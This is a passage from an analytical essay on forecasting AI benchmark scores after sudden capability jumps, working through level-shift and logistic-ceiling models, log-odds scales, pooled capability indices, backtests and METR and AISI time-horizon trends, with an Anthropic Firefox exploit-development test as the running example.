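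The level-shift forecast almost exactly matches Mythos 5's score, but it relies on an assumed old rate of progress of 0.5. With a rate of 0.25, the same method would have predicted 82%, and with 1.0, 96%. Nobody had measured the old rate, because Opus 4.6 was the only point on the frontier before the jump. Anthropic had also tested Sonnet 4.6, but two models from different lines do not give a rate of progress. Testing older models would still have left the old rate almost unknown. If an older model had failed all 250 trials, its true success rate could have been anything up to about 1.5%, which is higher than Opus 4.6's measured score.

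With a second point after the jump, the forecaster has enough equations to solve for D and c, and a third point can check the answer. But measuring the old rate takes at least two informative points from before the jump, so the forecaster needs at least four points in total to solve for D and c, and five to test the result.

Noise raises the number further. Suppose models' scores scatter around the true trend with a standard deviation of 0.5 log-odds. That is about the sampling error alone for a score of 98% in 250 trials. If releases are evenly spaced, the margin of error on the new slope falls as follows:

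| Points after the jump | 95% margin on the new slope, in log-odds per release |
|---|---|
| 2 | ±1.4 |
| 3 | ±0.7 |
| 4 | ±0.4 |
| 5 | ±0.3 |

If progress sped up from 0.5 to 1.0 log-odds per release, the forecaster would need about four points after the jump to notice the change, even with perfect knowledge of the old rate. By then the test may be nearly useless, because scores that start at 72.4% and gain 1.0 log-odds per release reach 98% at the fourth point and 99.3% at the fifth, or fewer than two failures in 250 trials.

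The Firefox frontier now has three points after the jump. A line through them rises by 0.6 log-odds per 30 days, give or take 0.2 from sampling error. That is about a fifth of the rate during the jump, so the jump's pace clearly did not continue. It is still unknown whether 0.6 is faster than progress before the jump. To find out, a forecaster has to take the earlier rate from benchmarks with a longer history, for example by using the pooled index of cyber benchmarks in which the research organisation Epoch AI also finds a big jump at Mythos Preview.

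### Why early points do not fix the ceiling

The logistic curve with a free ceiling is attractive because growth on any test has to end somewhere. But when p is far below the ceiling L, its formula is nearly the same as plain exponential growth:

p ≈ L × e^a × e^(bt)

Early scores determine only the product of the ceiling L and the starting factor e^a, so a curve with half the ceiling and twice the starting factor fits them almost equally well.

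In the following example, one test has a ceiling of 100% and the other 50%. On each test, the odds of success relative to its ceiling double with every release.

| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling 100% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.8% | 7.4% | 13.8% | 24.2% | 39.0% | 56.1% | 71.9% | 83.7% |
| Ceiling 50% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 6.9% | 12.1% | 19.5% | 28.1% | 36.0% | 41.8% | 45.6% |

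With 250 trials per release, the two curves' scores at the fifth release differ by about four successes, less than one standard error. At the sixth, they differ by about 12 successes, still less than two standard errors. The difference becomes clear only at the seventh release, and by then the model on the lower curve has already passed half of its ceiling. Real forecasts are harder because the forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate, and a slightly slower rate can look like a lower ceiling.

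A jump creates a further difficulty by skipping the middle of the curve, where the bend would be visible. For three evenly spaced scores p₁, p₂ and p₃, the ceiling that makes a logistic curve pass through all of them is:

L = p₂(p₁p₂ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₃) / (p₂² − p₁p₃)

A curve fitted to the scores 0.8%, 72.4% and 88.4% levels off at 88.4%, Mythos 5's score, leaving no room for improvement. The first score is uncertain, but changing it to 0.1% or 2.9% moves the ceiling by no more than about 0.1 points. Accounting for chance in Mythos 5's trials would widen the ceiling's range to about 84% to 92%. Mythos 5.1 then scored 98.0%, above that range.

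The estimate looked precise because the curve has only one growth rate. To rise from 0.8% to 72.4% in two months, that rate must be so high that growth is over by June. Any slowdown after a jump therefore looks like a ceiling, even if progress has only returned to a normal pace.

Other evidence in June seemed to point to a ceiling near 90%. Anthropic notes in the September card that Mythos 5 gained at least partial control of the program in 90.0% of trials and fully succeeded in 88.4%, so almost every trial that made any progress ended in a working exploit. Mythos 5.1's result later showed that not all of the remaining tenth were impossible, but a forecaster in June could reasonably have concluded that they were.

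Some tests have a real ceiling below 100%. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce a described flaw, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 made the target software crash in 99.4% of tasks but reproduced the right flaw in only 83.8%, hardly more than its predecessor. Examining the failed tasks is a better way to tell a real ceiling from an apparent one than fitting a curve. If experts can solve those tasks, the ceiling is higher than the current score, but it may not be if the descriptions fit several flaws equally well.

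A score near a benchmark's ceiling can also hide a large difference in ability. Epoch AI found that several of the benchmarks initially used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were close to saturated, which made the gap between them in exploit development hard to see. On ExploitBench, a newer test that divides an attack into 16 stages, Anthropic measured an average of 9.90 stages for Mythos Preview and 4.44 for GPT-5.5. A curve fitted to the older benchmarks would have shown progress levelling off when ability had jumped.

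The same problem is worse for S-curves fitted to time horizons, because a time horizon has no maximum value to limit guesses about where the curve levels off.

### Does the last gain predict the next one?

Extending a line assumes that models will keep improving quickly on a task where they have just improved quickly. In 2022, the essay *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* tested this assumption on published scores from language models of different sizes. For each task, it compared the gain from a small to a medium model with the gain from the medium to a large one.

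For Gopher, a language model from the AI company DeepMind, the first gain was from a small version to one with 7 billion parameters, and the second was from 7 billion to the full 280 billion. The correlation between the two gains was about zero on both BIG-Bench and the subjects of MMLU. Gains on Gopher also did not predict further gains on DeepMind's next model, Chinchilla. Converting the Gopher scores to log-odds made no difference. For Google's PaLM, gains from 8 to 62 billion parameters explained only about 4% of the variation in gains from 62 to 540 billion.

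Readers objected that the data were too noisy to reveal a pattern. Many MMLU subjects have only around 100 questions, and the smaller models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Different training runs of the same model would also give different scores. One critic argued that the 62 tasks amounted to a single observation, because all the results came from the same few models.

The essay's author replied that noise alone should produce a negative correlation between the two gains. If the medium model is lucky on a task, its score makes the first gain too large and the second too small. The smallest Gopher models did show this negative pattern. But another reader pointed out that a correlation near zero must contain some real persistence, just enough to cancel the noise. The author thought it unlikely that the two would cancel every time.

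A simple model helps to judge this dispute. Suppose each task has its own steady rate of improvement, which varies between tasks with variance τ², and each score has independent noise with variance σ². The correlation between successive gains is then:

(τ² − σ²) / (τ² + 2σ²)

The correlation is −0.5 if there are no real differences between tasks, 1 if there is no noise, and zero if the two variances are equal. A correlation measured on about 60 tasks has a margin of error of roughly ±0.25, and any ratio of τ² to σ² between 0.4 and 2 gives a correlation within that margin of zero, so a result near zero doesn't require the coincidence of equal variances. For a test of 100 questions with scores near 50%, the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, so tasks whose true gains had a standard deviation of 3 to 7 points would give results like those in the essay. The cancellation is less remarkable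 than the author believed, particularly because the comparisons shared benchmarks and models.

The test shows that one measured gain was nearly useless for predicting the next on those benchmarks, but it does not prove that progress on a task is inherently unpredictable. A forecaster who has only one earlier gain faces the same noise and cannot remove it. If successive gains are uncorrelated, the best guess for a task's next gain is the average gain across similar tasks, regardless of the size of its own last gain.

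Another reason to expect a smaller gain after a jump is that people look closely at a benchmark because it has just jumped, so they are choosing cases in which luck probably helped. The essay compared model sizes on short questions, so its result may not carry over to successive releases of agents. But the Firefox frontier showed the same pattern, with a step of 5.78 followed by one of 1.07.

### No scale is the true one

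Log-odds make many score curves straighter, but equal steps in log-odds may not be equal steps in ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no available measure of AI capability is an interval scale, meaning one on which a unit always stands for the same amount, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Test scores lack this property. Someone who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but not necessarily 50% better.

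Statistical models that convert scores to ability have the same problem, according to Lewis, because the analyst chooses the link function, the curve that connects the two. Analysts usually choose the logistic curve, which measures ability in log-odds. Other curves can fit benchmark data just as well but imply different distances between AI models. Changing the curve mostly preserves the order of the models, but it may undermine claims that progress is accelerating or slowing down.

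The Firefox results confirm this. The normal-curve scale in the table below, known as probit, replaces the logistic curve with the normal distribution.

| Scale | Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 71.6 | 16.0 | 9.6 |
| Log-odds | 5.78 | 1.07 | 1.86 |
| Normal-curve scale | 3.00 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Factor by which successes rose | 90.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
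| Factor by which failures fell | 3.6 | 2.4 | 5.8 |

Almost all the gain in the success rate came in the first step, but the last step cut the failure rate by the largest proportion. Which measure matters depends on the use. An attacker who needs one working exploit cares about the rise from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding, while someone who wants to run an agent unsupervised cares about the remaining failures.

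The logistic curve also assumes that a task has one level of difficulty for every model. When Anthropic removed the crashes from the two most exploitable bugs in the Firefox test, Mythos Preview's score collapsed, but Sonnet 4.6 did better. From a few transcripts, Anthropic suspected that Sonnet 4.6 had recognised the two bugs as promising and wasted its attempts on them. Without them, it explored the others more thoroughly. A single difficulty number can't represent a change that makes the test harder for one model and easier for another.

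Lewis also points out that benchmark designers choose tasks that separate current models from slightly better ones. For example, Anthropic built the Firefox test from crashes that Opus 4.6 had found but could almost never exploit, so the first score was bound to be near zero. The size of the jump partly reflects that choice of tasks.

These arguments weaken claims about how much more capable a model has become. They matter less for predicting the next score, because a forecaster can judge a scale by the accuracy of its forecasts without claiming that it measures true ability. In June, extending the last two Firefox results to September gave 96.3% with a constant rate of decline in failures, 96.9% with log-odds and 97.7% with the normal-curve scale, all close to the actual 98.0%. In April, extending the jump alone gave June forecasts of 92.6%, 99.9% and 99.99% on the same three scales. On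 those forecasts, Mythos 5 would fail between 18 times and almost never in 250 trials, but it failed 29 times.

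## Does it help to pool many benchmarks?

One test rarely gives enough data points after a jump to estimate a trend, but the model whose score jumped has usually taken many other tests, some with results going back years. If a single underlying ability drives all these scores, a forecaster can estimate its trend from all the results together. The forecaster then needs the new test's results only to estimate how hard its tasks are compared with older ones.

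### One scale for models and benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on a common scale. They give each model a latent capability score, a single number for its ability that they estimate from its results on many benchmarks. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the S-shaped curve behind log-odds, C_m is the model's ability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α_b sets how quickly scores rise with ability, and it is steep when a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard. In log-odds, the equation is a straight line:

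ln(s / (1 − s)) = α_b × (C_m − D_b)

The data are 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four in five of the possible model-benchmark pairs are missing. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' results link their benchmarks. To ensure enough overlap, the researchers left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. A computer then adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

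Many sets of numbers would fit equally well, because the predictions stay the same if you add the same amount to every ability and difficulty, or if you stretch the scale and reduce the slopes in proportion. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, the common-sense test WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1.

The fit uses no dates, yet the best models' abilities rise almost in a straight line over time. They gain 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65). Extending the line gives an ability of about 4.4 by October 2028. The rate hardly depends on which benchmarks are in the pool, since random subsets gave a median of 0.54. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 has a larger effect, lowering the rate to 0.42.

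### From one new score to a forecast

The equation can turn a single result on a new benchmark into a forecast:

1. Take the tested model's ability from its results on other benchmarks.
2. Assume a slope for the new benchmark, for example from older tests of a similar kind.
3. Solve the equation for the new benchmark's difficulty.
4. Raise the ability by 0.55 for each year ahead and calculate the new score.

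The log-odds of success then grow by 0.55 × α_b a year, so the forecast depends largely on the assumed slope, α_b. If the best model scores 10% today, the forecast for a year from now is 25% with a slope of 2, 50% with a slope of 4 and 90% with a slope of 8. Estimating the slope requires scores from at least two models of different ability.

Ho and colleagues think their method also overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models still score near zero on them, where the curve is flat. Forecasts for a benchmark whose scores have not yet jumped will therefore tend to be too late.

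The Firefox test shows how this works. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of the latent score, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150. One unit on Ho and colleagues' scale is about 24 ECI points. By the end of May 2026, three Opus models had scores on both the Firefox test and the ECI. The last column below comes from a straight line in log-odds fitted to those three models alone, using the ECI values that Epoch AI has since published.

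| Model | ECI | Firefox success rate | Rate on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| Mythos 5 | 162.5 | 88.4% | 88.1% |
| Opus 5 | 161.6 | 52.4% | 76.3% |

The ECI used for Mythos 5 is that of its public version, Claude Fable 5. The line predicts Mythos 5's score almost exactly but Opus 5's poorly. Ordering the models by general ability instead of release date also removes the false rises and falls caused by mixing Anthropic's product lines.

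The close match for Mythos 5 is partly luck. Epoch AI's 90% interval for that model's index runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which corresponds to Firefox scores from 28% to 99%. The line also depends on two models that had only two and three successes. And the calculation uses Mythos 5's actual index value, which a forecaster would have had to predict too.

Across all five models, one ECI point corresponds to about 0.9 log-odds on the Firefox test, a slope roughly 20 times as steep as WinoGrande's. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. At that pace, scores on a test this steep would rise from 5% to 95% in about six months, so ordinary progress would have produced something close to a jump.

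This also gives a rough value for the old rate of progress, which could not be estimated from the Firefox scores alone. Fourteen points a year is about 1.0 log-odds per 30 days on the Firefox test. The frontier rose by 5.8 log-odds in the 61 days between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, when the trend would have added about 2. After the jump it rose by 0.6 per 30 days, no faster than the old rate. The evidence therefore favours a level shift, with Mythos Preview arriving three or four months earlier than the trend predicted.

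### Do pooled forecasts beat simpler ones?

A backtest is a better check than a single case. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of predicting the best models' scores. Two predicted a benchmark score directly from release date or training compute. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability with a straight line, then converted it into a benchmark score with an S-curve.

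They tried two general measures. PC-1, the first principal component, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures most of the differences between models. Elo is a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The data covered 38 models and six benchmarks. The researchers fitted each method to the older models, predicted the next group, added that group to the data and repeated the process. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

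| General measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Using PC-1 as an intermediate step cut the error of the date-based forecast by about a third. The gain was small with training compute, and using Elo made the forecast much worse. These averages come from few frontier models, and some forecasts reached only two months ahead. The six benchmarks were also sets of questions, not the longer agent tasks the method was meant for.

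For those tasks, Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo, because few frontier models had all the necessary benchmark scores. They made a low forecast for models with simple agent software and a high one for models with the best software available. For January 2026, they forecast 54% and 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The forecasts differ because the agent software greatly affected scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks with the researchers' simple software and 62% with the best public version.

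On Cybench, a set of security challenges, they forecast scores of 55% and 66% for January 2026. They expected the best agents to reach 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. A straight line in log-odds from the 66% forecast for January to the 90% forecast for December passes about 75% in early April, when Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran. Even if the model had failed all five challenges that Anthropic left out, it would have scored 87.5%. Progress was at or beyond the early end of the forecast interval.

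The researchers had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative, because they fitted their curves mostly to models from before reasoning models became widespread. Their interval still extended much further toward later dates than toward earlier ones.

An earlier method pooled the sizes of improvements instead of abilities. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, first studied world records for finishing video games quickly, where each new record tends to be a smaller improvement than the last. They then applied the idea to 1,552 record-breaking results on 435 machine learning benchmarks. In their model, the size of improvement number t on benchmark c, in log-odds, follows:

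ln(size) = α_c + β × ln(t) + noise

Each benchmark has its own starting level α_c, but the model assumes that these levels cluster around a common average. This random-effects structure means that data from the other benchmarks help estimate the level of a benchmark with only two or three records. Erdil and Sevilla held back the last improvement on 254 benchmarks and predicted it from the earlier improvements. The mean absolute error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no change.

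Their estimates also imply that after a single improvement, only about 15% of the surprise should carry over to the next forecast, because the variance between benchmarks is 0.20 and the variance of the noise is 1.16 (0.20 / 1.36). The jump on the Firefox test was 27 times the typical first improvement in their data. With that weighting and the usual decline in the size of successive improvements, the model predicts a second step of about 0.23 log-odds, with a 95% range of 0.02 to 2.2. The actual step was 1.07, which is well above the central forecast but inside the range, whereas a repeat of the jump would have been far outside it.

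The central forecast was probably too low because the data end in 2021 and come largely from research papers that beat each other's records by small margins. Frontier models now arrive months apart, and each brings a larger improvement than those papers did. The forecasting model does, however, imply about a 1 in 50 chance of an improvement ten times larger than recent ones.

### Has the general trend itself sped up?

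A pooled trend helps only if its rate is stable. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the rate was stable on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks. For each measure, the researchers compared eight curves, which ranged from a single straight line, the slowest-growing, to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The others were lines with a break, quadratic and exponential curves, and a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models.

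They judged each curve by how well it predicted later data. They first fitted it to the earliest four or five points and measured its error over the following six months, then added one more point and repeated the process. They also checked whether dropping part of the data would change which curve predicted best.

Separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models had both a one-off gain and a trend two to three times as steep. On the ECI, they improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the others. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test is better evidence that progress sped up than of its exact rate.

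WeirdML was the only one of the four measures that a single straight line fitted best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent training at its format, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and training by reward works well. A forecaster in a domain without such checks has less reason to use the faster rate.

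Recent accelerations are much harder to establish. Ho and colleagues simulated data from dozens of models a year to test how soon their method would detect a doubling in the rate of progress. It usually took two or three months, but the method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that did not contain one. On real data, the method estimated that progress became 1.95 times as fast after April 2024.

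The result for a single new model can depend almost entirely on where the analyst places the break in the trend. Anthropic used its own version of the ECI to compare the slopes before and after a chosen model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Mythos Preview raised the slope by a factor of 1.86 if the break was at Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.28 if it was at Opus 4.6, the next model.

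In November 2026, METR published an outside estimate for Anthropic based on seven more months of results and on access to internal data. METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), the calculation on Anthropic's index gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said it would not be surprised by a true value near 1.3 or 3.

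Forecasts vary widely across that range. If the best model scores 10% on a benchmark with a slope of 4, the best score a year later would be 50% at the old rate, 66% at 1.3 times that rate, 90% at twice the rate and 99% at three times the rate.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's overall judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The dispute matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy includes a warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from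 Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

The speed-up looks smaller across the whole industry. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speed-up factor fell to 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. METR suggested that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

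Even the 1.4-fold acceleration is uncertain, because in the public ECI values it depends on the date used to divide the two periods. The best score rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025, and to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Both periods show a rise of about 15 points a year, so there is no acceleration. Moving the dividing line two months later, to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, gives 13 points a year before it and 18 after, or 1.4 times as fast.

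### When one domain moves by itself

A single ability score cannot represent a model that improves in only one domain. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low ECI scores despite being very capable in their own field. A forecaster can see how far a domain departs from the general trend by looking at the residual, which is the difference between a model's actual score and the score predicted from its general ability.

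Some of these residuals differ by company. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. They took this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different skills. They advise anyone forecasting a single benchmark to check for such specialisation, and say that if they find it, extrapolating the benchmark's own scores may work better.

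When scores on a test rise steeply with general capability, a small gap in ECI points can mean a large error in the predicted score. Opus 5 scored 24 percentage points below the line on the Firefox test, a shortfall equivalent to only about 1.1 ECI points, or one month of general progress. A forecaster would have been nearly right about when a model of that strength would arrive but would have greatly overestimated its score.

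Epoch AI now also calculates the index for single domains. As *Domain-specific ECI* explains, a model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160. Because the method scales every domain to the general index, the scores can show that a model is unusually strong in mathematics, but not that mathematics is advancing faster than other domains.

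Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, though the 90% interval is wide, from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

Much of that lead was not specific to security. Anthropic placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the trend on its own general index. That trend rises 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead. The two indices use different benchmarks, so a two-month difference between them means little, especially with such a wide interval. The evidence suggests that the jump in exploit development came mainly from a large general improvement, which the Firefox test magnified because its scores rise steeply with ability. It does not rule out an extra gain from security-related training.

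Estimates are least certain for the strongest models, which makes forecasting after a jump harder. According to the notes on Anthropic's system card in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, most of the benchmarks in the company's pool were below Mythos Preview's level, which widened the uncertainty in its score.

### Gaps in the public record

Pooling relies on records that connect models, tests and dates, and these records are sparser than one might expect from the number of published scores. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to build a forecast from public data but ended up auditing the data instead. The audit covers 62 selected AI systems up to August 12, 2026, and identifies three bottlenecks.

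**Only seven of the 62 systems have both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon.** Developers of closed models rarely disclose compute, and METR had measured none of the open-weight models in the sample. A forecast of time horizon from compute therefore rests on seven systems, which include no open-weight models and no closed models released in 2026. Methods based on release dates, such as those of Ho and colleagues and Pimpale and colleagues, avoid this problem but cannot show what would happen if compute grew more slowly.

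**New versions of a test change the scale.** Costa compared seven models tested on both the old and new versions of METR's time horizon test. A doubling on the old version corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, so joining the two series without adjustment makes progress look faster. The 95% interval runs from almost no change in scale to a factor of 2.6. Reliably detecting a 10% change in scale would take roughly 23 to 31 models tested on both versions, but the comparisons in the audit had six or seven.

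Most of the evidence comes from METR's time horizon programme, which produced 52 of the 71 substantive quantitative results in the audit. These 52 results share the same tasks and statistical method, so an error in either would affect all of them. Costa selected the systems partly for their compute and capability records, and the exact shares would differ in another sample. Ho and colleagues draw on a wider range of sources, but the same caution applies to their method. If many of the benchmarks in a pool of 38 test similar skills in mathematics and programming, the pool contains less independent information than 38 unrelated benchmarks would.

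## Do task time horizons predict jumps?

A time horizon has no upper limit, so in principle it can keep measuring progress after scores on a benchmark approach 100%. It also expresses ability in a familiar unit, the time a human expert needs for a task. METR, which developed the measure for software tasks, has found roughly exponential growth in it since 2019. A forecaster can extend that trend to estimate when models will complete tasks of a given length. But extending the equivalent trend for cybersecurity in early 2026 would have underestimated two of the next major models. The trend is also a poor predictor of how suddenly scores on one benchmark will rise, because that depends on how similar the benchmark's tasks are to one another.

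### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It has five steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of two hours and eight hours give a task length of four hours.
2. Each AI model attempts every task several times, usually six to eight.
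3. For each model, METR fits a curve relating the success rate to the logarithm of task length.
4. The length at which the curve passes 50% is the model's 50% time horizon, and the length at which it passes 80% is its 80% time horizon.
5. METR plots the logarithm of the frontier models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. The slope of that line gives the doubling time.

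The curve in the third step is a straight line in log-odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the success rate, t is the task length and h is the 50% horizon. The slope β is how much a model's log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. An 80% success rate has log-odds of 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 1.39/β doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope of roughly 0.6 on METR's original tasks, which makes the 80% horizon about a fifth of the 50% horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 is typical. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives its 50% horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon as 25 minutes, which imply a slope of 0.57.

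A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long a model works alone. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

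### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025, METR estimated that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and repeated the calculation. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. It was 131 days (4.3 months) for models released since 2023 and 89 days (2.9 months) for those released since 2024. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at 3.6 months.

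These figures cover different periods and different tasks, and January's shortest estimate was already below November's, so they do not show a steady acceleration from seven months to 3.6. Changing the tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131. On the new tasks, the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

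Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time chosen. Over two years, a horizon grows about 11-fold if it doubles every seven months and about 100-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

METR has also been running out of long tasks. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people successfully completing only five of them. None is longer than 30 hours. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 12 times the bottom, a difference of 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at November's rate. A single model could therefore be half a year ahead of the trend without METR's measurement showing it clearly.

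### How fast should a score rise?

The slope β is how much the log-odds of success rise each time the horizon doubles. A rise in score from 2% to 70% is a rise of 4.74 in log-odds, from −3.89 to 0.85. With a slope of 0.6, that takes 4.74 / 0.6 = 7.9 doublings, or about 240-fold growth in the horizon, from roughly a ninetieth of the tasks' length to 2.7 times their length. For eight-hour tasks, the horizon would have to grow from about 5 minutes to 21 hours.

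| Slope (log-odds per doubling of task length) | Doublings from 2% to 70% | Months if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11.8 | 83 | 56 | 43 |
| 0.6 | 7.9 | 55 | 37 | 28 |
| 1.0 | 4.7 | 33 | 22 | 17 |
| 2.0 | 2.4 | 17 | 11 | 9 |

At METR's average slope, a rise from 2% to 70% would take more than two years and several model generations, even with the fastest of these doubling times. It should take longer still on a benchmark whose tasks vary in length. On this calculation, any such rise within one or two releases is a clear departure from the trend.

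That conclusion holds only if the benchmark's slope is close to 0.6, and two cases suggest that it can be much steeper. The first compares GPT-5 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released about three and a half months later. In a follow-up to his work on cyber horizons, Peters reports that the success rate rose from 40% to 80% on CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known web vulnerabilities, and from 27% to 76% on OpenAI's internal security challenges. With a slope of 0.6, the time horizon would have to double 3.0 and 3.6 times to produce those gains. On METR's software tasks, the horizon grew only from 138 to 173 minutes between the same two models, or a third of a doubling. Either security skills improved about ten times as fast as software skills, or scores on these tests rise much more steeply with ability than METR's average.

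The second case is the Firefox test, where ordinary progress in general ability adds about 1.0 log-odds per 30 days. METR's average slope and a doubling time of 3.6 months would add only 0.16. The jump from 0.8% to 72.4% took two months. It would have taken just under six months at the faster rate and 35 months at the slower one. So most of the apparent break with METR's trend comes from applying METR's average slope to a test with a steeper one.

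METR's slope is shallow because tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI, while a benchmark of nearly identical tasks has a steep slope. To predict how suddenly a particular benchmark's score will rise, a forecaster needs that benchmark's own slope. Estimating it requires at least two models with scores above zero, which may not exist before a jump.

### AISI's cyber trend as a test

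The UK's AISI published doubling times for cybersecurity before the spring 2026 models arrived, so its series tests the method more fairly than a trend fitted afterwards would. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tasks such as reverse engineering a program or exploiting a flaw in a website. Experts completed more than a third of the tasks under timed conditions, and AISI used expert estimates for the rest. The paper focuses on the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025.

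In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI said it could not yet tell whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

The size of the forecast's error is hard to measure. Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours would take 4.9 doublings, which at 4.7 months each puts the date at about August 2027. In spring 2026, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt. This comparison exaggerates the surprise if other models were already ahead of Sonnet 4.5. It also rests on only six tasks, few of which AISI has timed with people, and the longest takes 12 hours. When a model solves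 nearly every task, there are too few failures to show where its success rate would begin to fall, so the upper end of its horizon is almost unknown.

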